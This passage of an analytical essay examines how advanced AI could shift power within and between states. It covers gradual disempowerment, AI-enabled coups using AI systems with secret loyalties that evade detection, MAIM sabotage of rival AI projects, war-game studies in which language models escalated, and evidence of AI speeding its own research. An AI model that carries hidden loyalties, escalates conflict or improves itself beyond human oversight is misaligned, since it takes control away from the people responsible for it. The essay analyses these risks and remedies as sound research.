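Garfinkel's argument involves an elite that chooses to resist democracy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that most people, and eventually the elite too, could lose their influence without anyone deciding to take it. They distinguish explicit influence, such as voting, from the implicit influence that people have because governments and firms cannot run without them. They think implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it. AI could weaken it in three areas of government:

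- **Taxes.** A government that lives on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. One that lives on taxes from AI companies has much less reason.
- **Police and soldiers.** Human forces can refuse orders, and a ruler who harms the population too badly harms their families. Automated forces would remove both restraints and could detect a protest before it grew.
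- **Law.** Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the rules. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, it could become too complex for people to use or challenge.

Competition would drive the process, because a firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that did not, and a government that relied on people might fall behind its rivals. Companies could also spend their growing profits on political influence, which would make limits on AI harder to pass. Elections might continue throughout. In the milder outcome, people could be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little real say over government. In the worse one, they could struggle to afford food and housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

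Retired people cannot strike, yet public pensions cost roughly 8 percent of GDP in the average rich country, at least partly because pensioners vote. This suggests that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. But workers also support pensions, because they expect to grow old and many have parents who would otherwise need their help. A population in which hardly anyone worked would not have that support from workers.

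The end of mass armies provides another test of whether democracy depends on governments needing their citizens, though only a partial one, because governments still relied on citizens as workers and taxpayers. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and much of Western Europe did the same after the Cold War. Democracy evidently did not need conscription, since by Boix's count democracies rose from between 30 and 40 percent of countries to about 60 percent over the second half of the twentieth century.

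*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes uninterrupted progress in AI, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies as an assumption they share. That progress requires chip factories, power stations and investors who expect customers to have money to spend. Mass unemployment caused by automation could lead to strikes, bankruptcies or hostile laws that slow progress before AI makes people unnecessary. But a government that feared falling behind a rival might pay to keep AI development going.

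### Seizing power with few helpers

Automation could also make it easier to seize power suddenly, a danger Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). Coups have always needed many people: soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders, and technicians to keep services running. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed after three days.

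Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, each of whom has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all ten cooperate is about 11 percent. If obedient AI systems replace eight of them, the chance that the remaining two both cooperate is 64 percent.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A government or company could have AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that later users fail to detect. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

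The danger therefore depends on whom the machines obey as well as on how many people they replace. A military AI that reliably refused illegal orders could make coups harder, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family, but developers cannot yet guarantee such reliability. Economic automation matters too, because coup leaders who take a capital still need workers to cooperate. Kapp's troops had already taken Berlin when the strike defeated them.

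### How good is the comparison with oil states?

No country has yet automated most of its work, so the closest evidence comes from governments that get most of their revenue from oil. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare a future AI economy to these "rentier" states, which collect money from a resource and need little from most of their citizens. Rulers of such states have less reason to invest in their people because the return is poor. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that incentive even more than oil does, because oil companies still need some workers and oil eventually runs out.

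One sign of the change would be a shift in government revenue toward taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied only about 12 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies roughly 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies supplied as large a share as oil does in Saudi Arabia, the comparison with oil states would be much closer than it is now.

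Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries. They followed individual countries over time and found no general tendency for resources to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and found a harmful effect after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. If they are right, having a valuable resource matters less for democracy than whether the rulers collect the profits.

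Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource incomes between 1995 and 2014, slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog find that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt tend to spend more on the public. Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion. This explanation is worrying because rulers with automated police that could stop every revolt would lose this reason to spend on the public.

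Norway is the standard counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969, when it had been an independent democracy for more than 60 years and had capable courts, officials and newspapers. It saved much of the income in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti suggests that Norway's existing democracy helped protect it. Most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Rich democracies would have the same advantage in dealing with advanced AI.

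But Norway still depends on its people. Most Norwegians of working age have jobs, their taxes pay for much of the state, and their unions could still shut down the oil platforms. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions prevent the curse. Norway's success likewise can't show what would happen to a democracy whose citizens had no work to withhold.

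Qatar may be a closer match. Only about a tenth of its residents are citizens, foreigners do most of the work, and gas pays for comfortable lives and generous public services. Citizens have little power over the government, but they also had little before the gas money arrived. Qatar is therefore evidence that a state can keep people rich and powerless, but not that people lose power they already have when their wealth no longer comes from work.

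AI also differs from oil in ways that make the comparison less certain. A government can guard an oil field, but rival companies can build competing AI systems, and that competition could pass most of the gains to customers as lower prices. The large profits might then go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, electricity or land. On the other hand, a government with oil revenue still needs people to serve as police, while AI could replace police officers as well as the workers who pay taxes.

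### What the labour data for 2026 show

So far there is little sign that employers can do without workers in general. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which has the most detailed American evidence, uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others.

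Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no widespread displacement. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work.

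Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, more and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper that reported a 16 percent decline, argue that AI is not the most plausible explanation. For example, higher interest rates could have reduced hiring in the same occupations. But the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, well after rates had peaked, which makes that explanation less convincing. Other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

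The French pattern is similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Banque de France, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Fewer contracts were also ending, so hiring of young people may have fallen partly because existing employees are staying in their jobs.

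Canadian data give less reason to blame AI. Statistics Canada found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations with both high and low exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for young workers, but also for less educated ones, whose jobs are usually less exposed.

The American statistic that most suggests a loss of workers' power is their share of income. Pay and benefits for employees make up about half of gross domestic income. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century, but that broader measure also counts an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so the gap between the two figures does not show a sudden fall. Boix cites economists who date the decline in labour's share to the 1980s, so AI cannot have started it, though it may be adding to it.

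Labour's share of income is also an imperfect guide to workers' political leverage. In the example of the elite's choice, that leverage depends on how much output would disappear if workers stopped cooperating. The staff of a power station receive a small part of what the electricity is worth, but they can cut off a city's power. Similarly, a company that has stopped hiring graduates may depend even more on the experienced people it kept. A fall in junior hiring could still weaken workers eventually, because people who never get a first job don't become experienced staff.

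The French finance ministry's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption by firms is still modest. The studies also measure the AI of the past four years, so low displacement so far is weak evidence about systems that could do nearly every job.

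### Why rich democracies might survive

Boix thinks democracy is unlikely to break down in developed countries, for two main reasons. The first is wealth. In data from 1900 to 2017, democracy is more common in rich countries and in more equal ones, and inequality harms it less as incomes rise. A richer society has more money to compensate people who lose their jobs. Its elite should also resist redistribution less, because an extra dollar matters less to someone rich.

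That last point depends on what voters ask for. If they want a fixed sum, growth makes it easier to pay. The 20 units in the example are a fifth of an output of 100 but only 2 percent of an output of 1,000. If voters want a fixed share, the elite gives up a fifth of output however large output grows, and it is much less clear that losing a fifth of a fortune hurts a billionaire less than a millionaire.

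A more serious problem with relying on wealth is that it may not be what keeps rich democracies stable. Boix notes that dictatorships are rare among rich countries and are mostly oil exporters. These are also the rich countries that depend least on their citizens' work. Almost all other rich countries have both had wealth and needed their workers, so the historical data can hardly separate the effects of the two. Advanced AI could produce enormous wealth while removing the need for workers, which would make other rich countries more like the oil exporters in that respect.

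Boix's second reason is that voters punish governments that ignore their problems. If automation hurt the majority, politicians would have to respond with retraining, redistribution or limits on the technology. Many democracies handled earlier industrial change this way, although mass unemployment helped to destroy Germany's democracy. Boix also describes two obstacles to such a response. Employers supported public schools and health care partly because they needed capable workers, and AI companies with few employees would not. Money could also outweigh votes. The richest 0.01 percent of American households supplied 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012.

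The outlook is worse in poorer countries. Many grew by using cheap labour to make goods for export, and Boix expects automation to bring some of those factories back to the countries that buy the goods. The poorer countries' governments would then have less income to share, and many of them do not face competitive elections.

### How much time would voters have?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. New abilities can appear quickly, but firms must find uses for them, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Electricity took about forty years to transform factories, because owners had to redesign their buildings as well as replace steam engines with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people to move into supervising and controlling AI, which would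 preserve some of their leverage.

A French survey from early 2026 partly supports them. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were already using generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. Firms have adopted AI much faster than they adopted electricity, but reorganising work around AI is taking longer.

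Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, shares the worry about workers' leverage and doubts that adoption will stay slow. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that slow adoption will "merely buy us time", because new companies built around AI can replace old ones that fail to change. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He also argues that displaced workers will find it harder to move than farmers did when they took factory jobs, because AI will also be good at the new jobs. Amodei's company sells AI, so he knows the technology unusually well but also has an interest in making it sound powerful. Still, the comparison with electricity is weaker for AI because AI can help plan and carry out its own adoption.

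Even a delay of ten or twenty years would be valuable, because voters could act while employers and governments still need them. Amodei favours more progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies. Boix suggests taxing robots to give everyone some capital at birth, from which they could spend only the returns. Norway shows that a democracy can save a windfall on this scale for its citizens. Its parliament passed the law creating the oil fund in 1990, six years before the government made the first deposit.

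It is hard to make such promises last. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, nineteenth-century elites gave people the vote because a promise of higher wages or lower taxes was not believable, since the elite could break it once the protests ended. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and the vote helped to solve it by giving people lasting power. Workers facing automation would have a similar problem. They could win a generous income while they were still needed, but they would then have to rely on those who gained from automation to keep paying it.

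Giving people shares would be harder to undo than giving them a yearly payment, because a government could end the payment with a new budget but would have to openly confiscate shares that millions of people own. Neither would be safe from a government whose automated police and soldiers obeyed one person, so rules about who commands those forces may matter more than any particular tax.

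## AI and sudden shifts of power between states

AI could threaten the peace among the great powers if it leads one of them to expect that it will soon be much weaker than a rival. A government that expects this has a reason to attack while it can still win, even if neither side wants a war. This argument is older than AI, and its strength depends on how large and fast the shift in power is.

### Why a declining state might attack

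War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that can foresee its likely result would both be better off agreeing to a similar outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why they sometimes fail to agree. One reason is that governments hide their strength and bluff about their willingness to fight. Another is a commitment problem, in which two states could share a gain peacefully but one cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain once it becomes stronger.

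Suppose two states, one of them declining, dispute something worth 100 in each of two periods. Each loses 10 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state would win today with probability 0.6, so it expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 from attacking. If it waits, its rival can give it at most 100 in the first period. In the second, it can count only on what it could get by fighting then.

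| Chance of winning later | Value of attacking now | Most it can expect from waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 110 | 100 + 30 = 130 | Waits |
| 0.2 | 110 | 100 + 10 = 110 | Could do either |
| 0.1 | 110 | 100 + 0 = 100 | Attacks |

In the last row, war is worth 110 to the declining state and 70 to its rival, so both would do better by avoiding it and splitting the full 200 into 120 and 80. But only 100 is available in the first period, so the rival would have to hand over the other 20 in the second, when the declining state would be too weak to gain anything by fighting for it. The rival would then have no reason to do so, and the declining state knows this in advance. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it has no reason to fear an attack.

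The same loss of power is less dangerous when it happens gradually. With a third period worth 100 added to the example, attacking at once is worth 170 to the declining state. If its chance of winning drops straight from 0.6 to 0.1, waiting is worth 110. If the chance falls to 0.45 in the second period and reaches 0.1 only in the third, waiting is worth 180, and the rival can offer enough to keep the peace at each stage. So a rival's growth alone is not enough to cause a war.

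Under Powell's (2006) more general condition, bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. The exact threshold depends on who gets those savings, and the table assumes the stronger state does. If the weaker state could secure the full savings of 20 in the second period, it would wait even when its later chance of winning was 0.1.

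Even a small shift in power is dangerous if the resulting advantage lasts. If the second period were worth 1,000 instead of 100, a fall in the declining state's chance from 0.6 to 0.55 would make it attack. This matters for AI because some people expect that whichever country first builds a sufficiently powerful system will stay ahead indefinitely.

Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect. If each side lost 100 by fighting in the original example, attacking today would be worth only 20, and waiting would be better however weak the state expected to become. Nuclear weapons also limit how much a weaker state can lose later, because a state that can destroy its rival's cities can refuse demands that threaten its survival.

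The German generals' fear of Russia in 1914 fits the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim, quoted by Fearon, that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the claim is too sweeping, since Prussia was gaining on Austria when it went to war in 1866. Large shifts in power have also passed peacefully. Britain did not fight to stop the United States from overtaking it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly. A list of wars leaves out such cases, so it makes shifts in power look more dangerous than they are.

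### Programmes that rivals cannot see

In Fearon's model, power shifts regardless of what either state does. In practice, a government often has to invest in weapons before its power grows, and its rival may be able to stop it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails if the rival can see the investment perfectly, because a believable threat of preventive war deters the government from starting a programme that would provoke one. If the government can hide the programme, it may hope to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

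Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) argues that the United States attacked mainly to prevent Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American leaders had less trust in their intelligence agencies to spot a threat in time, and they demanded conclusive proof that Iraq had disarmed. UN inspectors returned in late 2002 but could not provide it. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear programme. North Korea did have one, but a preventive war there would have done far more harm, because North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses on South Korea with ordinary artillery.

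The political scientist David Lake thinks self-deception on both sides better explains the Iraq war, since Washington ignored evidence that the weapons programmes had ended and Saddam Hussein underestimated American resolve. The two explanations are compatible, because ambiguous evidence made a mistaken war possible and biased readings of it could have made the war more likely.

Governments can see only part of a rival's AI programme. Satellites can photograph large data centres and their power stations, but they can't show how good the models are or whether researchers have found a way to train them with a tenth of the computing power. A government could therefore overestimate a rival's progress, as the United States did with Iraq's weapons programmes, or miss a breakthrough.

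AI also differs from a nuclear bomb in that companies would build it even if it had no military use. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack deters a state from investing in weapons because the investment is costly and its only benefit is a shift in power. A government that stopped AI development to reassure a rival would also give up new medicines, products and tax revenue. Such threats should therefore be less effective at preventing AI programmes than weapons programmes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before either side develops it.

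### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, an influential paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), argues that no great power would let another build AI that could dominate it, and that states would use sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

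They describe a series of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spy on the rival's project.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for example by bribing an insider to corrupt the training data.
3. Attack it openly with hacking, perhaps disabling the cooling systems or a nearby power plant.
4. Bomb or fire missiles at the data centre.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent largely exists already, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. To stop sabotage from escalating into war, they propose that governments say in advance which AI projects they would treat as dangerous, build large data centres far from cities,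 and allow inspections so that rivals can leave ordinary commercial AI alone.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, criticised the analogy with nuclear deterrence in a 2025 reply. The largest difference is that nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, while sabotage must come before a rival succeeds. A nuclear threat has succeeded if nobody has to carry it out, but a state has to repeat sabotage each time the rival's project recovers. The Stuxnet computer virus, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

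Stuxnet also shows that sabotage doesn't always lead to war. But frequent sabotage would still be dangerous, because if each act had a 2 percent chance of starting a war, twenty acts would together have a 33 percent chance. The United States and China would also have much more at stake than a delayed enrichment programme, and each would be better able to retaliate than Iran was.

The other main objection, which Jason Ross Arnold made in a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, is that governments might not know when to act. Progress that comes from better methods leaves few outward signs, and developers can spread training across several sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's projects without revealing its secrets, but they accept that this is speculative. Without some such way to inspect projects, MAIM has the same weakness as the American policy towards Iraq,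 because a state must either act on doubtful evidence or risk acting too late.

Their description of the motive is more convincing than their claim that the result would be stable. Governments have repeatedly sabotaged or bombed nuclear programmes, including Iraq's in 1981, Syria's in 2007 and Iran's in 2025 and 2026, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, but did not attack. No government has made a large-scale preventive attack on a great power that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Judging by this record, governments would probably choose hacking over bombing as long as AI does not remove a rival's ability to retaliate.

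### Could AI expose submarines and mobile missiles?

Hendrycks and colleagues list several "superweapons" that could remove a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. One is a "transparent ocean", in which AI combines data from many sensors to find submarines. Others are the ability to locate every mobile missile launcher and a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. They distinguish these from weapons such as advanced drones or devastating cyberattacks, which could give one country enormous advantages while leaving nuclear deterrence in place.

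Fearon shows why a first-strike advantage is dangerous. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 and war costs each of them 10. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, each state expects 60 from a surprise attack. No division of 100 can give both 60, so any peace is unstable. If the probability is 0.55, each expects only 45 from attacking, so both prefer an even split. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, because a state that decides not to strike gives its rival the chance to strike first.

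Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that nuclear forces were already becoming easier to find and destroy because missiles had become more accurate and sensors had improved. AI would make these forces even easier to find by searching satellite images, radar and sound recordings much faster than human analysts can. The United States tracked many Soviet submarines during the Cold War, so hiding under water has never guaranteed safety.

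Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani concluded in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AI. The best reason is that an attack would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea and its enemy has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. There is still about an 8 percent chance that at least one survives, and a single American missile submarine can carry around 90 warheads. If the attacker would lose a thousand times more from the destruction of its cities than it hoped to gain, it would need at least a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each submarine to justify attacking.

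That calculation assumes that each submarine's chance of survival is independent of the others'. A breakthrough might reveal them all at once. But the attacker couldn't fully test it without starting the war, and would have to destroy submarines, silos, bombers and mobile launchers within minutes of one another. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft carried out more than a thousand strikes against Iraq's missile forces, but not one mobile launcher was confirmed destroyed. Sensors are far better now, but decoys and jamming have improved too, and AI can also help the side that is hiding.

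A leader who thinks the country's nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable could make war more likely even if no one has found a single submarine and a first strike would almost certainly fail. The government might build more warheads, plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack, or let local commanders fire without orders. Each of these measures protects the country's ability to retaliate but increases the risk of nuclear war by mistake.

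### When machines set the pace of a crisis

In 1914, mobilisation timetables left diplomats only days to stop a war. AI could cut that time to minutes by detecting targets, recommending responses and directing drones faster than commanders can check its output. Human review would then be a disadvantage in battle, so each side would have a reason to remove it if it thought the other would. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to lead armed forces to remove human review through a series of decisions that are each sensible on their own.

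Financial markets have already had this problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the main American share index down by about 9 percent, much of it within minutes. Prices of the most heavily traded futures began to recover after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. No outside authority can pause two armies in this way, and their losses could not be reversed the same afternoon, as much of the market's fall was.

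Direct evidence on AI and military crises comes mostly from games. In a RAND war game that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run eight imaginary countries and found that all five tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Those models are now very old, and neither study shows how real governments would behave. Still, both suggest that commanders who adopt such systems for their speed should not assume the systems will be cautious.

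Faster warfare is less dangerous if leaders still have time to decide. A country with secure nuclear-armed submarines can wait for confirmation of an attack, even if its computers recommend firing at once. AI might also prevent some false alarms by checking warnings against other sources. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement doesn't settle how much of the information reaching those people will come from AI, and it doesn't cover conventional fighting that could lead to a nuclear crisis.

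Fearon's reading of 1914 suggests that first-strike advantages alone are unlikely to start a war. European leaders had lived with the same military technology in peacetime, and striking first became a concern only late in the crisis. Fearon thinks such advantages mainly make other disputes harder to settle. If the same is true of fast AI weapons, they would be most dangerous in an existing dispute, such as the one over Taiwan.

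### Is AI progress speeding up?

A sudden shift in power is more plausible if AI can accelerate its own development. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an extreme case in which 10,000 copies of an AI do AI research, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

The best evidence of acceleration so far comes from one American company, Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research there. It reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that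 faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. But METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from this that AI could be improving itself without human help within a year.

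Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise calculates that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but wrote independently, without access to the confidential evidence. She judged that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace because of AI. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The compounding is the least certain part of the forecast, since one doubling doesn't show that a second will follow.

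The effect on the balance of power depends on how quickly China can follow. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Suppose American developers now progress at twice the old pace while Chinese developers keep to the old one. After a year, the Chinese would need 19 months to reach the level the Americans had already reached, and after two years they would need 31. If the Americans were only 1.4 times as fast, the gap after a year would be about 12 months.

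Chinese companies can use AI in their research too, so their progress will probably speed up. They can also learn from published work and from the answers of American models. But if each advance speeds up the next, a country that is slightly behind could fall further behind even as its own progress accelerates.

Other governments may not be able to tell which of these is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A foreign intelligence agency would usually see less than METR did, and might still have to judge whether a rival was about to pull far ahead.

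Even a developer's own assessment can lag behind its models' capabilities. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the danger of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An agreement between governments that relied on such thresholds would need independent inspectors to check whether models had crossed them.

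### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States is trying to slow China's progress by restricting its access to the chips used to train and run AI. Since October 2022 it has limited direct sales of the best chips, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop this, and it took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026).

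According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires anyone supplying advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what leading developers use, and it applies to the combined total for linked data centres. Operators already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

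The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might pass them on to China. It exempts qualifying American companies in those countries. Ten months earlier, the same bureau had made direct sales to China easier. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the bureau began reviewing some applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

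These controls could make war less or more likely, depending on which country fears decline. If American leaders fear that China will overtake them, slowing China gives them less reason to do anything more drastic. But the controls also widen America's lead, so China could become the declining state. Dale Copeland's argument about Japan in 1941 suggests that a country may fight when it expects to lose essential supplies such as oil. Chips are less urgent than oil, since China's army can operate without Nvidia's newest products and China is building its own chip industry.

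The controls could also affect the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war there would probably stop production. If China can't buy the best of those chips anyway, it has less to lose from a war than it would if trade were open, while the United States has more to lose. China would still lose its other trade with Taiwan and risk war with the United States, so the controls alone are unlikely to decide whether China attacks.

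Selling chips makes the buyer stronger, so it can ask for more later. Powell discusses bargaining over goods that strengthen their owner, such as territory that helps win the next war. Fearon showed that such bargaining doesn't have to end in war if each small concession shifts power only slightly. Governments can sell chips in small numbers, so they could adjust sales gradually in return for inspections or limits on military AI. Sudden policy reversals make such a bargain harder to rely on.

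### The first country to invent or the first to adopt?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies three industrial revolutions. He concludes that countries became powerful mainly by widely adopting technologies that many industries could use, and not usually by being first to invent a technology. Widespread adoption took decades.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through American manufacturing because the country trained many ordinary engineers. In the 1980s, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, partly because computers spread more widely through the American economy. On this evidence,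 a lead of seven months or even two years in building AI models should matter less than how many people each country trains to use them.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and in all of them people had to learn and install the new technology themselves. AI could shorten that process by writing software, teaching workers and eventually operating factories. The evidence from METR doesn't show whether this will happen, because it concerns how fast a company improves its models, not how fast armies and industries use them.

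In a 2025 essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, who has also studied AI-enabled coups, argued that one country could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world if AI made economic growth keep speeding up. A small head start would then turn into a large difference in size. A country one year ahead of an otherwise identical rival is 3 percent larger if both economies grow by 3 percent a year, but twice as large if they grow by 100 percent a year.

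Such an outcome would require growth far outside historical experience. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If other countries grew by 3 percent a year, the time it would take the American share to reach 90 percent would depend on American growth as follows:

| American growth per year | Years until it produces 90% of world output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50 |
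| 30% | 14 |
| 100% | 5 |

No large economy has sustained growth of 30 percent a year. China grew by roughly 10 percent a year for three decades, but much of that came from adopting technology that already existed. The table also assumes that other countries don't adopt American AI, although American companies would want to sell it to them. New factories, power stations and mines take years to build, which would slow the leader and give others time to respond.

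If Ding is right about AI, power should shift slowly enough for states to keep adjusting their bargains, as they did when the United States overtook Britain. The main exception would be a single weapon that worked without wide adoption. The atomic bomb was such a weapon in 1945, when the United States needed only a few bombs and aircraft to use it. An AI system that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would be another. The slow spread of electricity would give little reassurance to a rival that believed such a system was a year away.
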